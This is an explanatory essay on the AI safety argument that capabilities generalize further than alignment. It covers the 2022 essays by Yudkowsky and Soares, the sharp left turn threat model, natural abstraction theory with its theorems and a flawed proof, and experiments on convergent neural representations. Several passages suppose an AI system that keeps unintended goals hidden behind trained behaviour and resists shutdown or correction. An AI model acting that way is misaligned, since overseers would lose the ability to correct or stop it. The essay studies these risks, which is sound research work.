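# The argument that convergent abstractions make AI capabilities generalize further than alignment

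## The argument and the terms it uses

In AI safety research, the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment is a prediction about how AI systems will behave in situations unlike those they were trained on. Capabilities are what a system can do, such as predict, reason, plan and bring about results. Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues the goals its trainers intended. The claim is that capabilities will carry over to unfamiliar situations but alignment may not, in which case a system could competently pursue a goal that nobody chose. The best-known versions of the claim are in two 2022 essays, *AGI Ruin* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and *A central AI alignment problem* by Nate Soares, who both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. The claim is disputed, and the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes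 Further Than Capabilities* (2024).

One proposed explanation of the claim draws on the theory of abstraction. An abstraction is a short summary of part of the world that keeps the information relevant to the rest of the world and drops other detail. For example, the temperature and pressure of a gas summarize the motions of a vast number of molecules, and for most purposes an engineer needs only those two numbers. If the structure of the world makes certain summaries work better than others, very different learners should arrive at the same ones, and a learner with a bad summary should keep encountering the errors it causes. According to this explanation, nothing similar would lead a learner back to the goals its makers intended.

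### Training and what it leaves open

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with adjustable numbers called parameters. There can be billions of parameters or more, and training sets their values. The trainers choose a loss, a formula that gives a high number for bad outputs and a low number for good ones. For a language model in its first stage of training, the loss on each piece of text is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the piece that came next. The loss is 0.69 when p is 1/2 and 4.6 when p is 1/100. An algorithm called gradient descent then calculates which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss, shifts each parameter a little in that direction, and repeats. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope and η for the size of the step.

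Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead of a loss. The system tries something (a chess move, a proof, an answer to a user), a program or a person scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Both methods score only the outputs a network gives in situations that come up during training. Two networks that respond identically in all of those situations but differently everywhere else would get equal scores. Something other than the score, such as neural networks' tendency to settle on simpler solutions, then determines which one training produces.

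Generalization is how a trained system behaves in situations unlike those it was trained on, and a distribution shift is a change between the training situations and the ones it meets later. Small shifts are routine, as when a hospital buys a new scanner and software trained on the old scanner's images has to process the new one's. The shifts at issue here are much larger, and the system itself causes some of them. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, describes these in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), a review of the whole debate. He writes that a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, though nobody gave them any new data. A learner like this keeps acquiring new ideas and options, which keeps changing the situation in which it acts. Byrnes calls this a self-generated distribution shift.

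We can distinguish a capable system's world model, its picture of how things are and what causes what, from its goal, the outcome it uses that picture to bring about. The distinction hardly matters for a chess program, because its makers want it to win and every gain in skill brings it closer to that. It matters a great deal for skills that could serve many ends. Soares illustrates this with a task that Yudkowsky has long used, in which an AI has to put two strawberries, identical down to the level of cells, on a plate and then do nothing else. Copying a strawberry that closely takes enormous capability. If the system makes strawberries rather than using the same biotechnology for something else, its makers have shown that they can direct it. If it then stops, it is either corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down, or very well aligned with what people mean by "do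 nothing".

Moral knowledge counts as a capability because knowing what people value, and being able to answer ethical questions as a thoughtful person would, is part of a system's world model. Alignment concerns whether the system acts on that knowledge. Soares therefore treats language models' success on moral dilemmas as weak evidence either way about how hard alignment is.

### The two essays of 2022

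In June 2022, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with at least human breadth of ability, to kill everyone. He would be satisfied with alignment that gave a significant chance of anyone surviving. He says that none of the problems he lists is impossible to solve in principle, but that researchers are not on course to solve them in time and on the first serious attempt.

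Yudkowsky's argument for the claim starts with a constraint on trainers. They cannot let a system take lethally dangerous actions, watch whether people die, and then assign a loss. They have to train it in safe conditions and rely on its alignment to hold in dangerous ones. They cannot avoid this shift by keeping the system to familiar tasks, because the tasks he thinks it would have to perform are too large and costly for anyone to practise with a thousand failures. A useful system's capabilities must therefore generalize a long way, and the system is safe only if its alignment generalizes equally far. He adds that greater intelligence is itself a distribution shift, since it makes possible actions and ways of thinking that a weaker version of the system never had.

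Yudkowsky concludes that "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." He argues that questions about what the environment is like, and how to find out, have something like a single answer. A wrong belief leads to wrong predictions, which raise the loss, and gradient descent then changes the parameters that produced them. He describes this as "Reality hits back". A utility function, a formula that ranks outcomes from worse to better, is not corrected this way, because holding the wrong one does not lead to failed predictions. Many utility functions agree on every case in the training data but disagree beyond it, and several of them are stable, meaning that a mind that held one would still endorse it after thinking it over.

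Soares's essay came out the same summer, with help from his colleague Rob Bensinger. He expects that some team will eventually build a system that masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training for its most skilled feats, as people learned rocket engineering with brains that evolved long before rockets. He calls this point the sharp left turn, and predicts that alignment that looked solid before it will turn out to have been shallow. He imagines a company with every reason to feel reassured, because it has trained its systems in many simulated worlds to follow objectives written in English, to let certain characters switch them off, to refrain from strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft, and to answer moral questions well. When one system makes the turn, the training that made it accept being switched off stops working, even though the training that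 stopped it from wishful thinking (persuading itself that bad situations are unlikely) still works.

To explain this, Soares borrows the idea of an attractor from the study of moving systems. An attractor is a state that a system tends toward from many starting points. Soares argues that good capabilities form an attractor because many different kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking, and a simple logic underlies those lessons, much as arithmetic underlies every case of people pooling and sharing out apples. But what the system aims at is a free parameter of this attractor, meaning that the rest of the system leaves it undetermined. Similarly, a marble dropped into a long, level gutter reliably reaches the bottom, but where it stops along the length depends on where and how it was dropped.

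The textbook formula for rational choice shows the same thing precisely. An agent takes the action *a* with the largest sum Σ P(o | a) · U(o) over all outcomes *o*, where P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome given the action and U(o) is the value the agent sets on that outcome. Experience can show that P is wrong, but the formula works equally well with any function U. Real neural networks may not divide so neatly into a P and a U, and the two sides of the debate disagree about how far they do.

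In both essays, Soares and Yudkowsky say that nothing pulls a system's goals toward the intended ones. They also make the stronger claim that growing capability pushes against some of the habits trainers instil. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that is still running, so a capable planner has a reason to avoid shutdown whatever its goal is. Yudkowsky compares training a capable system to accept shutdown with training it on arithmetic in general while insisting that, as a special case, 222 + 222 = 555. The system might learn to answer 555 within the training examples, but this would not last long on new problems. If this push exists, loss of alignment is to be expected, whereas the absence of a pull would only make it possible.

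Neither essay reports an experiment. Both rely on one historical case, human evolution, which selected only for genetic success yet produced people who use contraception. Soares admits that most of the advance evidence he expects is evidence people have already seen, so today's doubters may keep doubting until it is too late. He says he would change his mind if a technical understanding of intelligence undercut his view, or if systems passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, though he cannot say in advance what those thresholds are.

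In *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (2022), Vika Krakovna, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind divided the claim into three: that capabilities will generalize to many domains, that alignment techniques which worked earlier will fail during the transition, and that people will be unable to intervene, either because they do not notice or because they notice but cannot make progress in time. They marked two further claims as optional, that capabilities in different domains all generalize together and that they do so in an abrupt jump.

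### Five premises

Abstraction theory offers the missing explanation of why learning about one part of the world should prepare a system for another. With it, the argument runs as follows.

1. The world has structure that different learners come to summarize in the same way.
2. Almost any task rewards a learner for grasping that structure and exposes its mistakes about it.
3. A system's capabilities therefore extend beyond the situations of its training.
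4. No comparable pressure holds the system's goals to the ones its trainers intended.
5. So, after a large distribution shift, capabilities may carry over and alignment may not.

The argument is a reconstruction that combines premises from separate sources. Premise 1 comes from abstraction theory, a line of research most closely associated with John Wentworth, and the other four come from the essays of 2022. Abstraction theory's central conjecture, the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that the world itself fixes a set of abstractions that most capable minds, including human ones, will use. A convergent abstraction is one that different learners arrive at independently under similar pressures. In the theory, natural latents are variables with certain statistical properties, defined in an attempt to specify mathematically which abstractions should be convergent.

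Yudkowsky would not accept the whole argument. He holds that questions about the environment have a single bucket of answers, which is close to premise 1. Later in the same list, he says that an AI does not build its thoughts from the concepts people use and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". The two statements are compatible, since two minds can predict the same events with quite different concepts, but the second is hard to reconcile with the natural abstraction hypothesis. It also shows that premises 2 to 5 could hold without convergent concepts, because correct predictions would have to agree even if the summaries behind them did not. Premise 1 adds a reason for premise 3. A summary learned in one setting will work in another if it tracks something the two settings share, and if that something is a feature of the world, other learners should find it too.

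A recent version of premise 2 appears in *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), an essay written at the AI company Goodfire. The essay argues that trainers never fully know what their training environment rewards, because of faulty labels, bugs and strategies they did not think of. General capability develops anyway, since it lowers almost any loss. If someone meant to teach a model to memorize weather data but trained it on Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, the result would be a poor weather model, but it might be smarter than before. A mistake of the same size in data meant to teach kindness would bring no similar benefit. For premise 3, the essay points to self-correction, in which a system finds and fixes its own errors without a trainer. A system pursuing a goal has its own reasons to find out why a calculation keeps failing.

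The word "comparable" in premise 4 allows for the pressure that trainers do exert on goals, through every loss and reward they design with good behaviour in mind. The Goodfire essay argues that this pressure has to come from people, who must aim it precisely, and that it ends when their supervision ends or when the system learns to get around it. Pressure toward a correct world model, by contrast, continues for as long as the system deals with the world.

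Premise 5 is weaker than the conclusion of Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote that alignment will predictably fail. Premises 1 to 4 support only "may not", because a free parameter can happen to have the right value, and trainers may find a way to set it. Concluding "will not" requires either the further claim about incentives that wear down trained habits or an estimate that only a small share of the goals that fit the training data are acceptable. An objector can also use premise 1 to challenge premise 4. If human values are among the abstractions that every capable learner finds, then a system will have the right target somewhere in its world model, and the remaining question is whether training can connect its goals to that concept.

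### Two readings of "generalizes further"

People who argue over the slogan do not always mean the same thing by it. Some use it to compare two traits that a system already has. If a system reasons soundly about cause and effect and is also honest, the slogan would mean that its sound reasoning holds up in a wider range of environments than its honesty does. That claim is far from obvious. Honest people usually stay honest when they move to another country, and premises 1 to 4 do not show that a goal a system really holds will weaken as situations become less like its training.

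The slogan can also mean that training produces capabilities more reliably than alignment. Suppose a company trains a system with human feedback on many different tasks, hoping to get both general skill and dependable good intentions. The prediction is that the company will get the skill, but instead of the good intentions it will get whatever happened to produce well-intentioned behaviour during training. If the tasks are varied and hard enough, there are few ways to score well without being capable, because memorized answers and narrow tricks stop working. But many goals, some no more complicated than the intended one, may lead to the same scores.

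The five premises depend only on this claim about what training delivers. Premise 4 is about which goals training selects, not how well those goals last. A system could keep its real goal unchanged through every shift and still fit the argument, provided that goal was never the intended one and merely led to the same actions as the intended one during training. "Alignment fails to generalize" is therefore a slightly misleading description, because the mismatch was there from the start and the shift reveals it. Soares's point about shutdown does concern habits that a system has and then loses, which is one reason to keep it separate from the five premises.

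If a trained habit of honesty holds up in new settings, that is direct evidence against the claim that honesty is fragile. It is evidence against premise 4 only if the intended goal and its rivals would have led to different behaviour in those settings.

The argument also does not require the change to be sudden. None of its premises is about speed, and a shift that builds up over years takes a system as far from its training as one that happens in a week. Readers often assume that the sharp left turn happens overnight, or that it means AI systems rewriting themselves to become ever more capable, because Soares wrote of capabilities leaping forward and Yudkowsky thought that fast gains would probably break many safeguards at once. Soares expressly denies that he means self-rewriting, and points out that humans far outstrip chimpanzees without being able to redesign their own minds. Byrnes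 takes the danger seriously but would bet on a transition more gradual than a single training run, perhaps lasting a couple of years. A slower change would still help by giving people more chances to notice a wrong goal and retrain the system before it can resist, though Byrnes expects them to waste most of that time. The DeepMind researchers address this possibility in their separate claim about whether anyone can step in.

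## What makes an abstraction convergent

The details worth keeping about a thing seem to depend on what one wants to do with it. A plumber and a jeweller care about different properties of copper, and a mind with stranger purposes might care about properties that neither has noticed. Defending Premise 1 therefore requires explaining why different learners would still arrive at the same summaries.

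Wentworth splits the natural abstraction hypothesis into three claims. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system can hold all the information about the system that is relevant far away. Human-compatibility is the claim that people use these summaries in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of minds learn and use roughly the same summaries. Premise 1 needs only abstractability and convergence. Even if AI systems all learned one set of concepts and people used another, AI capabilities could still generalize for the reason the argument gives, though people would find the systems much harder to understand.

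### Information at a distance

Most facts about an object make no predictable difference to anything far from it. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), an exposition and critique of Wentworth's work, gives the example of a mouse running from a cat. The movement of each hair on the cat has some physical effect, but noise swamps it long before it reaches the mouse, so the mouse would gain nothing by tracking hairs. The cat's position and direction matter a great deal to the mouse, and just as much to a dog chasing the cat or an owner trying to get it indoors. These three have very different goals, but nearly the same facts can help them.

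*The Telephone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) made this idea mathematical by comparing the world to the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. Suppose the message is either "dish" or "fish", with equal odds, and each player has a 1% chance of passing on the wrong word. The message starts with one bit of information (the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question), and the second player receives 0.92 bits of it. After a hundred whispers, only about 0.013 bits remain, and the last player does little better than guess. But if every player reliably passes on a four-letter word, the word's length survives however long the line is. Over a long enough chain, information either passes almost perfectly at nearly every step or disappears.

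The formal theorem concerns a chain of messages M0, M1, M2 and so on, in which each message depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. In the version that Chan and colleagues proved, there are functions f1, f2, f3, … with two properties:

- P(M0 | Mn) = P(M0 | fn(Mn)) for every n, so fn(Mn) keeps everything in the nth message that helps to predict the original.
- As n grows, fn(Mn) converges in probability to a single random variable, so summaries taken at two late points in the chain will almost certainly be almost the same.

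For the proof, let fn(Mn) be the conditional distribution P(M0 | Mn), the probabilities that someone holding message n should assign to each possible original. This has the first property automatically. The second follows from the mutual information I(M0; Mn), the number of bits that the original and the nth message share. Passing a message on can't add information about the original, so I(M0; Mn) never rises along the chain. It also can't fall below zero, so it must level off. Once it has, a player who holds a late message would learn almost nothing more about the original from an earlier one, so the two messages give almost the same probabilities.

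Wentworth adds that information can pass from one message to the next without loss only if some quantity has the same value in both with probability 1. He calls such an equality a deterministic constraint. In a sealed box of gas, the "messages" can be snapshots of all the molecules at successive moments. Collisions soon scramble the individual positions and speeds, but the energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay the same. Physicists describe a gas using these quantities or equivalent ones, and Wentworth believes most human abstractions work similarly.

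A constraint can also emerge from many copies, even if no single copy is reliable. Someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, with a typical error of 1 mm in each, and throws the original away. They then cut two copies of each copy, and so on. After 20 rounds there are about a million strings, and each is typically off by about 4.5 mm. But their average is still within about 1 mm of the original length, and it would stay that accurate however many rounds followed.

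In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Leon Lang called the mathematics "pretty tautological". To predict M0 from Mn, it is enough to keep the odds that Mn gives for M0, and since information cannot be lost forever, those odds eventually stop changing. Lang suggested that Wentworth wants something like pressure or an average to replace the list of odds, and nobody had a general way to find such quantities. His objection to the proof seems right to me. A list of odds can be as complicated as the system it describes, so the theorem does not show that the surviving information is small, which is what abstractability requires. Wentworth had once written that this claim was "basically proven", but after Chan and colleagues objected, he agreed that he had been overexcited.

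The theorem also concerns infinitely long chains, a limit that ordinary concepts never reach. A gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away, but it is lost in the noise for an observer in another galaxy. Most useful abstractions hold over intermediate distances, and the theorem does not determine which abstractions those are.

### Natural latents

The telephone theorem requires dividing the world into successive layers, and a different division can give a different answer. Wentworth's later theory, developed with David Lorell, doesn't use layers. It starts from the redundancy of information that survives, meaning that many separate parts of the world each contain it. If a quantity passes intact through every layer, an observer can work it out from any one of them.

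In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who both predict two observable things, X1 and X2, such as two distant chunks of the same gas. Each agent explains the connection between X1 and X2 with a latent variable, a quantity in its model that it does not observe directly. Alice and Bob make identical predictions about X1 and X2 but may use completely different latents. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent corresponds to something in Bob's model, whatever that model is.

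Their answer depends on two conditions, which a natural latent Λ satisfies exactly or approximately. The first, mediation, holds if X1 and X2 are independent given Λ, so that someone who already has Λ learns nothing about one from seeing the other (I(X1; X2 | Λ) = 0). The second, redundancy, holds if each observable alone determines Λ, so that H(Λ | X1) = 0 and H(Λ | X2) = 0, where H(Λ | X1) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing X1. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a good approximate example. Each chunk of the gas gives nearly the same reading, and once someone has that reading, the exact motions in one chunk don't help predict those in another.

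The main result is that if Bob's latent Λ satisfies mediation and Alice's latent Λ′ satisfies redundancy, then Λ′ is a function of Λ, so anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could in principle calculate Alice's. For discrete variables, the proof of the exact case takes five steps.

1. Redundancy means that Alice can calculate Λ′ from either observable, so there are functions f1 and f2 for which Λ′ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1.
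2. Bob assigns the same probabilities to X1 and X2 as Alice does. So in his model, too, f1(X1) and f2(X2) are equal with probability 1.
3. Fix any possible value λ of Bob's latent. By mediation, X1 and X2 are independent given Λ = λ. Since f1(X1) depends only on X1, and f2(X2) only on X2, these two are also independent given λ.
4. Pick any value v, and let p be the probability, given λ, that f1(X1) = v. Because f1(X1) and f2(X2) are always equal, the probability that both have the value v is p. Because they are independent, it is also p × p. So p = p², and p must be 0 or 1.
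5. The probabilities of all the values add up to 1, so exactly one value has p = 1. Call it g(λ). Whenever Bob's latent is λ, Alice's is g(λ), and so Λ′ = g(Λ).

Informally, Bob's latent has to contain all the information that X1 and X2 share, and Alice's latent is part of that information.

If Alice's latent is natural, every latent that Bob could use to explain the connection therefore contains it, though perhaps in a different form. This makes it the smallest possible explanation of the connection. It is also the largest quantity that an observer can calculate from either observable alone. If Bob's latent is natural too, each latent is a function of the other, so the two differ only in how they label the same information.

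Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Suppose Alice's latent satisfies mediation, and she wants a guarantee that it will translate into Bob's model whatever latent he picks. Bob could pick X1 itself, which satisfies mediation because once X1 is known, nothing more can be learned about it. Alice's latent must then be a function of X1. Bob could also pick X2, so her latent must be a function of X2 as well. Redundancy means being a function of each, so only a natural latent can come with this guarantee.

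### Approximation, and a coin

Hardly anything in the world satisfies these conditions exactly, so the approximate version matters more. Let ε_med be the mediation error, I(X1; X2 | Λ), and let ε_red be an upper limit on both redundancy errors, H(Λ′ | X1) and H(Λ′ | X2). The theorem then becomes

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

In words, someone who has Bob's latent is uncertain about Alice's by at most the sum of these errors. Wentworth and Lorell prove it by manipulating diagrams, but two standard inequalities give the same bound:

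- H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(Λ′; X1 | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X1)
- I(Λ′; X1 | Λ) ≤ I(X1; X2 | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X2)

Substituting the second line into the first gives one mediation error and two redundancy errors. Small departures from the ideal conditions therefore cause only small errors, as long as Alice and Bob still agree exactly about X1 and X2.

Suppose Alice and Bob each watch a different 1,000 flips of a coin whose bias (its probability of landing heads) is unknown. If the coin is roughly fair, each can estimate the bias with a standard error of about √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016, so their estimates will usually be close. The bias also explains everything the two batches have in common, because once it is known, Alice's flips don't help predict Bob's. But the result of Alice's 17th flip can't be recovered from Bob's batch or from her other flips. If Alice built a latent out of the bias and that result, it would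 still satisfy mediation but fail redundancy, and Bob's model need not contain anything that corresponds to it.

The bias is an imperfect example because 1,000 flips cannot determine it exactly, so it satisfies redundancy only after some rounding. Wentworth and Lorell work out a very coarse version, in which the latent is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about this majority, nearly all of it from coins close to fair. By the theorem, the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

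But the majority side is a poor mediator. It accounts for only about 0.9 of the roughly 3.9 bits of information that the two batches share, since it does not distinguish a coin that lands heads 55% of the time from one that lands heads 95% of the time. Finer rounding would capture more of the shared information, but the two batches would give different rounded values more often. With 1,000 flips, no rounding makes both errors negligible, so even this textbook case has a natural latent only in a fairly loose sense.

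### A failed proof and its repair

The coin's unrounded bias fits a weaker definition that Wentworth and Lorell had used in earlier work. A stochastic natural latent must satisfy mediation, and someone who has seen one observable must learn little more about the latent from the other, but they don't need to be able to calculate it from either. For the coin, the second batch adds only about half a bit of information about the bias. Researchers can look for stochastic latents in data fairly easily, but the translation theorem above is about the strict, or deterministic, kind. Wentworth and Lorell therefore wanted to prove that wherever there is a good stochastic latent, there is a deterministic one nearly as good.

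In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that relied on a lemma from their essay *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. The lemma concerns a latent about which X1 and X2 carry nearly the same information. If a fresh random draw based on X2 alone replaces this latent, the new latent should be nearly as redundant as the old one. The essay claimed that the error would grow at most ninefold. In October 2025 Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a case where it grew more than tenfold. They traced the mistake to a step that shrinks all the errors until a simple approximation should apply. The approximation requires two sets of probabilities to become nearly equal, but they never do, because the shrinking makes both smaller without changing their ratio. Wentworth and Lorell confirmed the problem, found cases in which the error could grow without limit, and estimated a more than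 80% chance that this was a fatal flaw in a large part of their theory.

Within about two weeks, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) proved a version of the lemma with a different measure of error. The original measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is how much worse predictions are on average when they use one set of probabilities and another is true. It gives little weight to events that are rare under the true set, even if the false set makes them common. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each set with the average of the two, so it penalizes mismatches in both directions. With this measure, the errors after redrawing are at most five times the sum of the original errors.

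In 2026 Lorell proved the original claim too, using language models to write the proof in Lean, where a computer checks every step. The claim is that for any stochastic latent over two observables with finitely many values, there is a deterministic latent whose total error is at most a constant times the stochastic latent's. The first version of the proof gave a constant of 1,771, and later versions lowered it to 96. The smallest constant that works is at least 1.948, and numerical searches suggest it is about 2.

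The size of the constant matters because a deterministic latent always exists, though it may be a poor one. Harwood points out that a latent that never varies satisfies redundancy perfectly, and its mediation error is the information that the observables share. A latent that copies one observable has no mediation error, and its redundancy error is the uncertainty that remains about that observable once the other is known. Both latents are useless as abstractions, and an interesting latent must have a smaller error than either. For the coin, the latent that never varies has an error of 3.9 bits. The bias, as a stochastic latent, has a total error of about 1 bit, so a constant of 96 only guarantees a deterministic latent with an error below about 96 bits, which the latent that never varies already achieves. A constant of 2 would guarantee one with an error below about 2 bits, which would improve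 on the 3.9 bits.

The translation theorem uses the deterministic definition throughout, so it never depended on this work. But the failed proof cast doubt on how often the theorem would apply.

### What the theorem leaves open

The most demanding assumption is that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions about X1 and X2. Of the five premises, premise 2 provides the pressure toward correct predictions, so this theorem is about two learners' concepts after that pressure has made their predictions agree. The theorem gives no reason to think that learning will reach that point, and it doesn't address how much data or computing power learning would take.

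Two agents whose predictions nearly agree, as measured by log loss, can still have very different natural latents. Suppose that X1 and X2 are strings of a million random bits, and that Bob is sure they are unrelated. Alice thinks X2 is a copy of X1, but allows a chance of 1 in 2⁵⁰ (about one in a quadrillion) that they are unrelated. If Bob is right, Alice's log loss is at most 50 bits higher than his on two million bits of data, so by this measure they nearly agree. But Alice's natural latent is the entire million-bit string, while Bob's is empty. The example is contrived, since Alice would be almost certain of something that one look at the data would refute, but it shows that similar predictions, measured this way, don't guarantee similar concepts.

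Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same two observables. Chan and colleagues show how much can depend on this with an example of two particles that are always both on the left or both on the right. Each particle's position contains information about the other's. But physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and in that description the same system may have no redundant information at all. Chan and colleagues found no theory of which variables are the right ones. The 2025 theorem does not supply one either, but it only requires Alice and Bob to share one pair of observables, not to agree on every detail of the world.

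Even with agreed observables, there may be no natural latent. An exact one exists only when X1 and X2 are independent given the value of some deterministic constraint between them. Their joint distribution can be written as a table with a row for each value of X1, a column for each value of X2, and the probability of each combination in its cell. An exact natural latent is informative only if the possible combinations fall into separate blocks that share no rows or columns, with X1 and X2 independent inside each block. The latent is then the label of the block. If every combination has some chance of occurring, however small, there is only one block and its label carries no information. This is why Wentworth and Lorell say that the interesting cases are usually approximate. How often good approximations exist depends on the physical world and cannot be derived from a theorem about probabilities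 alone.

If a natural latent does exist, Bob's model contains it only in the sense that someone could calculate it from his latent, and that calculation might be impractically long. Chan and colleagues give the example of a cryptographic function that scrambles data easily but is practically impossible to undo. In information-theoretic terms, the scrambled data contains everything the original did, but nobody without enormous computing power could use it. If an AI's concepts were related to human ones in this way, the theorem would hold but wouldn't help anyone trying to interpret the AI. This seems to me the most serious of the 2023 criticisms that the later work leaves unanswered, because people who hope for shared concepts generally want concepts they could recognize.

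The critique lists other gaps. At the time, no theorem established that selection or training would lead a learner to use natural abstractions, and no result picked out individual concepts. A gear's temperature and rotation speed are both redundant, but so is three times the temperature plus half the speed. The mathematics describes all the redundant information together, without dividing it into the pieces that people name. The critique also objects that Wentworth regarded the hypothesis as mainly empirical but had not run any major experiments on it. It reports that Wentworth said one earlier proof, meant to give the abstractions a convenient mathematical form, was wrong, and that he thought there was an 80% chance that the statement it was meant to prove was false.

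There are informal reasons to expect learners to use natural latents where they exist. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a system with limited room to pass information between its parts will tend to keep the smallest sufficient summary, and a natural latent is the smallest one that explains the connection. A system that has to keep working when some of its inputs fail will tend to rely on quantities it can recover from several places, and a natural latent contains all such quantities. Both pressures plausibly apply to brains and neural networks. But the first is weak in a system with plenty of spare capacity, and neither proves convergence, so the case for it in actual learners has to come mostly from studying trained systems.

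The theorem also doesn't involve goals. Alice and Bob could have exactly the same concept of temperature, yet Alice might want the room at 18 degrees and Bob at 30. Shared abstractions might still matter to alignment, because goals have to be stated in terms of some concepts, and people mostly value things like music and family rather than arrangements of particles. Whether human values are themselves natural latents is a separate question.

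## How far trained systems converge on the same abstractions

The theorems leave open whether real learners end up with shared abstractions. This is fairly easy to test in neural networks, because researchers can feed two networks the same inputs and record all of their internal activations.

### Comparing two networks

For each input, a layer of a network produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called its representation of that input. Researchers compare two networks by looking at how the representations of different inputs relate within each one. For example, if a trout and a salmon have similar representations in one network, and a lorry has a very different one, they check whether the same holds in the other network. They don't compare the lists entry by entry because the 17th number in one network's list has no particular connection to the 17th in the other's.

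One common measure of convergence is the overlap of nearest neighbours. For every input i, researchers find N_A(i), the set of k inputs whose representations are closest to it in network A, and N_B(i), the same set for network B. The score is the average of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k over all inputs, so if k is 10 and the sets share three members on average, the score is 0.3. Two unrelated networks would score k/(n − 1) on average, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

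Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses all pairs of inputs at once. Let X and Y be tables with a row for each input and a column for each number in the representation, shifted so that every column averages zero. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This amounts to listing how similar each pair of inputs is in network A, making the same list for network B, and measuring how well the two lists match. A perfect match scores 1.

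Both measures can also compare a network trained on pictures with one trained on text. Researchers give a picture to the first network and its caption to the second, and treat the two as the same input.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things, with pictures and sentences as the shadows of a single world.

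Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks had similar representations, while those of weak models varied more. They also compared vision models with language models, using captioned images from Wikipedia. The better a language model predicted text, the more its nearest neighbours for each item overlapped with those of the vision models. But the highest overlap score was only about 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

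"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of convergence. As a network is trained on more tasks, fewer representations are good enough for all of them, which is close to premise 2. Larger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best representation, if one exists. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the choice among representations that fit the data equally well.

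Huh and colleagues also showed that convergence would occur in an idealized world. Their learner sees two observations, a and b, and has to judge whether they occurred close together in time or came from unrelated moments. It does this best if the similarity of its representations of a and b equals, up to a constant, log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))], which measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. If every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, two pictures occur together exactly as often as the matching sentences do, so a learner that saw only pictures would end up with the same similarities as one that saw only sentences.

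Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, so the proof doesn't cover them. Colours come closer to the case it covers. Huh and colleagues derived one map of colours from how often they occur together in images and another from language models, and both roughly matched how people perceive colour similarity.

### What the scores measured

Part of the trend toward higher similarity scores in larger networks came from how similarity was measured. In EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), the computer scientist Maria Brbić recalls asking why two untrained, independent networks should get any similarity score above zero. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić found two reasons why larger networks score higher even when they are unrelated.

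The first is width, the number of entries in each representation. If X and Y contain pure noise, with d independent numbers for each of n inputs, CKA is roughly d/(n + d) rather than zero. With 1,024 inputs and a width of 4,096, that is 0.8. Real representations are less evenly spread than noise, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it still grows with width. Width barely affects neighbour overlap, because its chance level depends only on the number of neighbours, k, and the number of inputs, n.

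Depth also inflates similarity scores. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two networks with 30 layers each have 900 pairs, while two with 10 layers each have 100, so the deeper networks tend to get a higher top score by chance.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the pictures at random, which destroys any real correspondence, and recalculated the highest score over all layers. They repeated this many times. If τ is a threshold that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed, the corrected version of a score s is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after correction, while the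 correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that capable networks increasingly agree about which inputs are neighbours, though not about the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

Unlike CKA, however, neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, separated these two differences with a measure meant to be global but to ignore distances. For each network they found the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs, and counted the links that two networks shared. This overlap also rose with capability, and across the 204 pairs its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968. But the measure is still partly local, because the tree always includes the link from each input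 to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of its links.

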